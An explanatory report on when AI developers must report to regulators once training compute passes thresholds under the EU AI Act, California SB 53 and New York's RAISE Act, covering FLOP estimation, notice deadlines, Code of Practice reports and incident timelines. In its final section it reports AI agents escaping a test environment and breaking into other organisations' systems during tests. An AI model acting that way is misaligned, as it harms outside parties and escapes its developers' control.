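# What AI developers must report, and when, after a training run crosses a compute threshold

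## How a training run comes to trigger a legal duty

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which a law treats the model or its developer differently. The European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois use such thresholds to decide which developers must report to a government or the public. The reports range from notices that a very large model is coming to alerts that something has gone seriously wrong with one. Most AI companies don't have to file any, because only the developers of the largest models reach the thresholds. The size of the training run often determines only whether a law applies, while a later event determines when a report is due.

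### What training compute measures

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the structure in which a computer combines them. During training, the computer passes some data through the model, compares the output with the actual data, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the next output comes closer. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. These steps are simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. One arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it.

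This total is easily confused with a speed because chip makers rate their products in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second in a number format common in AI work. In a week at that rate, the chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A single A100 would need roughly ten thousand years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is why developers run tens of thousands of chips at once.

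There is less agreement about which operations count toward the total. Developers usually begin with pre-training, a long run on a broad body of data. They then fine-tune the model on narrower material and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces the better ones. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, and that fine-tuning happens so often, frequently at other companies, that measuring it each time is impractical. They also thought leaving it out would make little difference, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Leading developers have since begun using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, so those figures are a weak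 guide now.

California's Senate Bill 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with that of the original run, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. The EU's rules also count compute beyond pre-training. A model can therefore cross a threshold after its main training run has ended.

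### Two ways of estimating it

Developers estimate the total rather than counting it step by step. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two methods, one that starts from the design of the model and one that starts from the hardware. The design method uses an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments into which developers split their training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the data forward through the model takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

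Take a model with one trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The distinction between active and total parameters matters for many recent models. The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token, so P is the total. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and P counts only those. If such a model had five trillion parameters but used one trillion on each token, its training compute would still be about 1.2 × 10^26, and a developer who entered the total would overstate it fivefold. The formula also omits some computation that grows with the length of the input. The Commission accepts this omission when the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens the model can take in at once, a condition that a trillion-parameter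 model easily meets.

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend part of the run waiting for data and for one another. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

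On the same assumptions, the trillion-parameter run above would take about 56 days on 50,000 H100s. It would pass 10^25 FLOP on the fifth day and 10^26 in the seventh week. The developer has to settle every number in that calculation, at least roughly, before it books the chips.

### Why legislators chose compute

The laws are meant to address what powerful models might do, such as help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack unsupervised. Testing directly for those capabilities requires a model that is at least partly trained, so a regulator who wants to know about a model before it exists needs another measure. In Heim and Koessler's comparison of the alternatives, risk estimates and capability tests track danger better than compute does, but they are hard to carry out and come late. The number of users is a fair measure of how much damage a failure could do, but nobody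 knows it until after release. Compute can be known earlier because it depends on decisions the developer makes in advance. The EU's AI Act makes the same point in its recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding text. Developers allocate their computing resources up front, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold.

Compute can serve as an early signal because it is connected with capability. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the model's error in predicting data. As the error falls, capabilities tend to rise. The Commission adds that compute combines the number of parameters and the quantity of data into one figure, so a single threshold can replace two. Heim and Koessler note that a company that rents out chips can check the figure without seeing how the model works, and that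 a developer cannot easily reduce it without also making the model less capable. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the targets of Senate Bill 53 as developers of the most powerful and expensive models.

California's statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions that decide who is covered. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

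Compute is not a good measure of danger, because some models trained with enormous compute pose little risk and some small ones may pose a lot. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, so models at a fixed threshold become more capable over time. Heim and Koessler accept these limitations and argue that a threshold should only pick out models for closer scrutiny, through notification and testing, and that the results should decide which safeguards a model needs. A duty to report fits that role better than, say, a ban would.

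### The two common thresholds

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, a category reserved for the most advanced models. The US state laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP and call a model above it a frontier model. The trillion-parameter example exceeds both thresholds, but a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed only the EU's.

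Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that pace the step from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP takes around 20 months. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, at or above 10^25 FLOP as of June 2025, with far fewer above 10^26. By the following spring, many considered the lower threshold outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update it. The Commission can do so without reopening the AI Act. In May 2026, its web page for developers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, described the threshold as under review.

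### Four events that start a deadline

The most direct arrangement ties the deadline to the threshold itself. The AI Act requires a provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before pre-training starts, so the notice can fall due before training begins. In the 56-day example, a developer that had settled its plans months ahead would already be late if it waited until the fifth day to start counting its two weeks.

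Deployment can also trigger a duty. In California, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report, a short public document on the model and its intended uses, before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The statute defines deploying as making the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. A company could therefore finish the example run, have its own staff use the model for six months, and owe no transparency report during that time.

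Incidents are harder to plan for, and the law has to define when a company counts as knowing about one. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which draws on the regulator's website, reports that New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they determine that one has occurred or learn facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The deadline does not start while an incident goes unnoticed, but a company cannot delay it by declining to draw the obvious conclusion.

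Other duties fall due on set dates, whether or not the developer has trained a new model. Large frontier developers operating in New York must register by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. In California, large frontier developers must send the state, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, unless they set another reasonable schedule and tell the state in writing.

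The size of the training run determines when a report is due for only the first of these four events. For the other three, the threshold determines who is covered. California's statute, for example, uses the figure of 10^26 only in its definitions. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much compute, so a company can become one on the first day of a run. Passing 10^26 later in the run requires no filing. A frontier developer is subject to the deployment and incident deadlines, which may arrive much later, or never if the company doesn't release the model and no incident occurs.

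A second test, based on revenue, also applies. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer, with additional duties, if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. One of these duties is to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how the company manages catastrophic risk, for as long as it remains a large frontier developer. Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a frontier developer can become a large one on 1 January because of its revenue alone.

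### Which laws apply in December 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's July 2026 postponement concerned the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems. California's law and South Korea's AI Basic Act have both been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois's Senate Bill 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The US federal scheme, which used a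 10^26 threshold for reports to the Commerce Department, lapsed when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. The federal measures of 2026 are a new executive order and a set of bills that have no legal force unless Congress passes them.

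## European Union: the two-week notification

Article 51 of the AI Act determines which general-purpose models count as systemic-risk models, and Article 52 sets out what their providers must include in their notice to the Commission and when they must send it. The two-week period can start before the training run does, so developers may have trouble telling when it begins.

### Which models need a notice

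Under *Article 51*, a model enters the category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 10^25 FLOP threshold creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, which the provider can try to rebut.

The European Commission can add other tests of capability, such as benchmarks, through a delegated act, a legal measure it can adopt without passing a new law. It had adopted none when it published its guidelines in July 2025, so only compute could oblige a provider to notify. That meant either the model's own total or, in some cases, the amount another company had used to modify it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement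 on them.

The provider must notify the Commission even if it is based outside the EU. A model reaches the EU market when a company first supplies it there, for instance as a download or through a chatbot or an API. The Commission also treats a model used only internally as being on the market if the company needs it to deliver a product or service to others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU.

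The Commission expects companies to give notice before release if they are training a general-purpose model, or planning to, with a view to placing it on the EU market. The Act's definition of such a model, read alone, could suggest otherwise, because it leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that trains a model purely for research, or to sell elsewhere, apparently does not have to give notice unless its plans change.

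### When the two weeks begin

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers to give notice "without delay", and within two weeks at the latest. A provider that has its figures ready isn't supposed to wait until the fourteenth day. The two weeks start when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known that it will be met".

Early notice is meant to let the AI Office see which models are coming and start talking to their providers, according to the recital on advance planning mentioned in the previous section, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 112*. The EU's legislators thought this especially important for models that the developer plans to release as open source, because safeguards are harder to impose once anyone can download the model.

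Since that planning precedes the large pre-training run, the European Commission expects the provider to estimate compute before the run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the provider should monitor actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's life and notify the Commission if the forecast changes. The Commission also gives a looser version of the knowledge test, under which notice may be due before training is complete if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold.

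Suppose the 56-day run from the previous section begins on 1 September and passes 10^25 FLOP on 5 September. If the developer could count the two weeks from that moment, it would have until 19 September to give notice. But if it completed its compute estimate on 24 August, the notice is due by 7 September. If it signed a contract for the 50,000 chips in early May, with this run already planned, the deadline arguably passed in May.

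The notice can also come due before the provider's other duties for systemic-risk models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, which in this example is the fifth day of training.

### What goes into the compute figure

The figure is cumulative. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. That covers pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly updates the model's parameters. If a developer merges existing models or starts from another model's parameters, the compute used to make the original models counts too.

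Synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has generated, also counts if the public can't access it. The provider must include the discarded part: if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. This can add up to a lot. Generating text needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter, so a model with one trillion active parameters uses about 10^25 FLOP to write five trillion tokens:

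2 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^12) = 10^25 FLOP

A developer that trained a much smaller model on that text could reach the threshold because of its data alone.

Providers need not count toward the total any compute used for testing, failed experiments, research that only added to the staff's knowledge, or training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. They can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be impossible to tell that data apart from other public data. In distillation, where a developer trains one model on another's outputs, the original training of the parent model doesn't count. But if the developer generated those outputs privately, the compute used to generate them would seem to count under the rule on synthetic data.

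The Commission accepts any estimation method if the result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider should document its assumptions and the uncertainty. It must count every operation equally, whatever the numerical precision, so training in a lower-precision format doesn't reduce the total.

Given that margin, an estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold, but the true figure could be as high as 1.1 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, a provider with that estimate should keep monitoring rather than notify at once, though it is debatable whether the provider could already "reasonably foresee" crossing the threshold.

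### Later training, and the one-third rule

Developers keep training models after release, and under the Commission's guidelines the result is still the same model. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes all further development by the provider, before or after the model goes on the market. Suppose a provider uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, then releases the model. A year later, it uses another 2 × 10^24 on an update. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, so the provider must notify the Commission.

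That reading goes a little beyond the Act's recitals, which describe cumulative compute as the computation used to enhance a model "prior to deployment". A provider in this position could argue that compute used after release doesn't count. The Commission would presumably reply that the additional compute was used before the updated model's own deployment.

When another company modifies a model, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 1.2 × 10^26 example, a third is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. The Commission thinks few modifications qualify today but expects the number to grow.

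If the original model was in the systemic-risk category and the modification passes the one-third mark, the Act's presumption also applies to the modified model, and the company that modified it must send its own notice. That company's duties to document the model and its training data cover only the modification.

If the modifier does not know how much compute the original took and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For someone building on the example model, that limit is a twelfth of the ordinary one. A developer that publishes its compute figure therefore keeps some of the companies that build on its model from becoming providers themselves.

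### What the notice contains and where it goes

Under Article 52, the notification must include the information needed to show that the model has met the requirement. For a compute-based notice, the European Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. For the example run, the provider would report 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and describe either of the two calculations from the previous section.

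A provider that accepts the classification could therefore file quite a short notification. The Commission's list does not include what the model can do, how the provider will make it safe or when it will go on sale. Later reports cover those subjects.

Providers must send the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform for submitting documents to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission offers downloadable technical guidance on using the platform. Its web page for developers also gives an email address for providers who need to notify. The page mentions that the AI Office has practical guidance available but doesn't set it out, so a developer may have to ask for it.

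### Arguing that the model poses no systemic risk

A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong for its model can send its arguments with the notice. It can argue, for example, that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission asks for evidence of the model's capabilities, such as benchmark results, and strongly advises providers to add details of its design, size, data and training methods. A provider that gives notice before training will not have results yet, so the Commission also accepts forecasts, such as those based on scaling laws.

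The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a better chance with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than with one at 1.2 × 10^26. The level of capability that the Commission regards as high-impact also rises as the leading models improve, so the case for a model just above the threshold gets easier as that model falls further behind them.

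The provider could instead concede that the model is among the most advanced but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission has ruled out basing this argument on the model's safeguards. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and reducing, though the provider can use the safeguards to fulfil that duty.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to respond to the provider's arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, it must first send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The Commission gives reasons for its decision either way.

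The provider has to comply while it waits for the Commission's decision. Its duties end when the Commission informs it of an acceptance, but after a rejection they date back to the moment the model met the threshold. If the example model passes 10^25 FLOP on 5 September and the Commission decides on 5 December, the provider has been under the duties for three months even if the decision is an acceptance, and a rejection means that a provider that had not been complying has been in breach for that time. The provider would avoid this period only if the acceptance arrived before the model reached the threshold, which is a reason to notify well ahead of training.

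After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the provider learns that the Commission relied on incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

### Models the Commission designates itself

If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model after learning of it and can fine the provider for the missing notice. The provider's duties still date from the moment the model met the condition.

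The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it decides, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, lists the main criteria: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

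For a model designated on these criteria, the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The article sets no deadline for first publishing the list, and the Commission appears not to have done so. The Commission's page on the article, which incorporates the July 2026 amendments, links to the guidelines but not to a list, and its pages for developers do not link to one either. The public therefore has no official way to check which models have been notified by providers.

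### The review of the 10^25 figure

Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technological change makes this necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient (ai-act-law.eu). Pressure to change it began before the duties applied. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September.

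The work has moved slowly since then. The European Commission (2025) released six expert reports on how to classify models, including one on compute thresholds. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, but the criteria for systemic risk had low priority, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, Bertuzzi reported.

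Raising the threshold would solve only part of the problem. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models probably exceed the threshold, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities are possible with less compute. A higher threshold would free some of those models from the presumption, but would make it easier for an efficient and capable model to stay below the threshold. Regnier said the Commission should also add benchmarks and other indicators of capability, the kind of work that the February note seems to have postponed.

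Until the threshold changes, a provider whose model is just above 10^25 FLOP has to submit a notification and, if it thinks the model is ordinary by current standards, make that argument for each model individually. Tens of models are on course to pass the threshold, so the AI Office could have many such cases to assess.

### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently. Under Article 101, the maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

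The maximum fine for a late notice is the same as for any other breach of the duties on general-purpose models, so the amount would depend on how seriously the Commission took the delay. The company risks a separate fine if it ignores a formal request for information or answers it incorrectly.

The Commission can now also evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A procedural regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how the Commission opens a case, how the provider can respond to preliminary findings and how long the Commission has to act.

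The duty to notify applied even during the year without fines. The European Commission expected providers that were already training or planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks of that date. A provider that still hadn't done so a year later became liable to a fine.

### Proving when a developer knew

A developer's logs record which chips ran and for how long, so there is evidence that a training run passed 10^25 FLOP. It is much harder to establish when the developer knew it would, and the Act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts or how certain that person has to be.

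A journalist or researcher who knows roughly how many chips a developer used, and when, can estimate the compute and work out the latest date on which the developer could have been unaware that the run would cross the threshold. For example, no developer could start a 56-day run on 50,000 H100s and expect it to stay below 10^25. Proving that the developer knew earlier would require internal documents such as budgets, chip contracts or training plans. Developers send their notices to the Commission confidentially, so without a leak, outsiders can't know when a notice arrived or show that it was late.

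The Commission is better placed because it knows the date of the notice and can demand documents, a power it first used in August 2026. It can also interview company staff and has opened a confidential whistleblower tool, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report on KIRO 7. An engineer who remembers when management approved the run might be the most useful witness. Providers should document the assumptions behind their estimates, and those records would also help, although the company writes them itself.

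The guidelines tell a provider to estimate its training compute before the large pre-training run but don't say how long before. A developer could reserve its chips in May, make the formal estimate in late August and count its two weeks from then. The Commission could argue that the developer should have foreseen in May that the run would cross the threshold. The developer could reply, sometimes truthfully, that it had booked the chips for several projects and hadn't decided how much compute any one model would get. The Court of Justice would have to decide which date starts the two weeks.

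The Commission can fine a company for negligence, so it doesn't have to prove that the company deliberately concealed what it knew. It could argue that a competent developer would have made the estimate sooner, but it would still have to establish a date on which the deadline expired.

That will be hardest for models near the threshold. A developer might plan a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then extend it past 10^25 because the early results were good. It could truthfully say that it hadn't known at the start that it would cross the threshold, and the 30% margin would make its original estimate look reasonable. Developers of the largest models can't claim that they didn't expect to cross it, so any dispute with them would be about how many weeks or months earlier they should have notified the Commission.

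## European Union: the reports that follow notification

The notice gives the Commission an estimate of a model's training compute and little else. Providers report on the model's risks later, in documents that most large developers have promised to send under a voluntary code of practice. The AI Act imposes the underlying duties but gives few dates for meeting them, so a provider's deadlines depend largely on whether it signed the code.

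### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). Only the incident duty requires the provider to send the AI Office information without being asked. The provider must do so "without undue delay", but the Article doesn't set a specific number of days.

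The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into a series of documents with fixed deadlines. It covers only systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, and most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's FAQ answer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

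Signing the Code reduces a provider's paperwork and gives it more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance, according to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD. But the Code's stated objectives include a warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory could meet every deadline and still be in breach of the Act. A signatory that misses a deadline hasn't necessarily broken the law, since the deadline isn't in the Act, but it has weakened its main evidence of compliance.

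Providers that don't sign the Code of Practice can use other appropriate methods to comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that these providers compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warn that they may receive more requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives his impression that the AI Office expects a company either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

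### The safety framework

A signatory's first document is its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks across its models. Under the Code, the company must confirm the framework, meaning that it has the necessary internal approvals, no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before putting the model on the market, whichever comes first. California requires large frontier developers to publish a comparable document.

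For the 56-day run that begins on 1 September, a developer that gives notice on 7 September must confirm its framework by 5 October, four weeks after the notice and three weeks before training ends. If it planned to release a model three weeks after the notice, the framework would be due one week after the notice, because it must be confirmed at least two weeks before release. The four-week period starts when the developer notifies, so a developer that notifies late also has until later to confirm its framework, subject to the same two-week limit.

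The legal duties start earlier, on 5 September, when the model meets the threshold. For the next month, the developer must assess and mitigate risks under Article 55 even though the Code does not yet require a finished framework.

Samwald and colleagues require the framework to contain:

- a general description of the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk, both those in use and those it plans
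- the points at which it will run quick evaluations of a model, for example after a certain amount of training compute
- its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including tiers of model capability and the safeguards it would need at each tier
- its estimates of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and how
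- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks, and how the company will update the framework

The estimates are unusual in a regulatory filing because they cover models that the company may not have started to train. The company can give the estimates as ranges or probabilities, and must explain its assumptions.

The AI Office gets access to the unredacted framework within five business days of confirmation, and the same limit applies to updates. The company must review the framework every 12 months after putting the model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or is not being followed. The review must record any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. The Code's delivery rule covers only the framework and its updates, so the AI Office might have to ask for the review.

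The Act's confidentiality rules protect what signatories send. Signatories publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The Code sets no date for publishing the summary.

### The Model Report

The framework describes the company's general approach, and the Model Report describes how the company applies it to one model, or to several if their safety measures can only be understood together. The report is due by the time the company puts the model on the market, and the company must complete a full risk assessment first.

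The assessment must cover four risks for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The company adds any other systemic risks it identifies. It has promised that if it can't show the risks are acceptable, it won't proceed until it has reduced them.

According to Samwald and colleagues, the report must include:

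- the model's design, capabilities and tendencies, how the company trained it and on what data, and the principles and standing instructions it should follow
- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company decided to proceed
- the results of the risk analysis and of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
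- the safeguards and their limitations, and the measures that protect the model from theft
- reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, where available, or a justification if no outside evaluator tested the model
- how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months
- anything about the model that materially changes the wider risks, such as reasoning that humans find harder to read

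The random samples give the AI Office a limited check on the company's account. Someone reading the actual answers may notice that a test was too easy or that the model misunderstood the task, which can be hard to see from a table of scores. The AI Office can ask for more samples if five aren't enough.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must then send an interim report without delay, with its justification for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risks. If the example model goes on sale on 1 December, the AI Office could therefore receive the test results about three weeks later. The public gets at most a summary that describes the risk assessment's results and the safeguards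 in general terms.

The deadline for a Model Report depends on when the model is placed on the market, so a signatory may not have to submit one for months if it only tests the model or uses it in-house, unless the Commission treats that kind of use as placing the model on the market. The signatory must still assess the model throughout its development and keep records that the AI Office can request.

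### Updates

A company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification no longer holds. These grounds can include a serious incident, further training that changes the model's capabilities, access to new tools, or better evaluation methods that cast doubt on the old results. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for most updates. But if the company deliberately changes a model already on sale, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

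The company must also update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. For the example model, the first update would be due around 1 June. The company can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model poses no more risk than one that has already been through the process. It must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of confirmation, with a log of what changed and why. The same 15-day extension may apply.

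### Serious incidents

Incident reports can be due at any time, including during training. Under the Code, the deadline for the initial report depends on the harm, and the company counts from the day it becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
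| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must file a report if it reasonably suspects that its model was involved, directly or indirectly, and the Code makes an exception only for "exceptional circumstances". The deadline for reporting a breach is shorter than the deadline for reporting a death, presumably because a cyberattack can still spread while the company investigates.

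In the initial report, the company gives the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes its response and any action it recommends to the authorities, and notes anything it doesn't yet know. While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs, and any related patterns, such as data on near misses.

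Suppose the example model breaks into another company's servers on 4 January, and its developer finds out on 20 January. The initial report is due by 25 January, because the deadline runs from the day the developer finds out. If the developer submits it on 25 January, the first update is due by 22 February. If the developer resolves the incident on 10 March, the final report is due by 9 May.

These reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Samwald and colleagues included no duty to publish them and stated that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

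The Code's deadlines resemble those in Article 73 of the Act. Under that article, a company must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if someone may have died and two if the infringement is widespread, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. But Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as certain products built with AI. The European Commission's draft guidance on the article, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), distinguishes incidents involving those systems from the incidents that model providers report under Article 55. For a model provider that hasn't signed the Code, the only deadline is "without undue delay".

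It may also be unclear whether an event qualifies as a serious incident. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force*, the criteria for reporting these incidents are among the questions the Code leaves open, which gives companies some leeway.

### The requests of August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office relied on what providers sent and on what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. It could not compel anyone to answer until 2 August 2026. In July, the month before it gained that power, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies told the Commission before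 the incidents became public. The officials gave no dates, so their account doesn't show whether the companies met the Code's five-day limit.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had used its powers that week. The same day, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies had been sent requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026)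 dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

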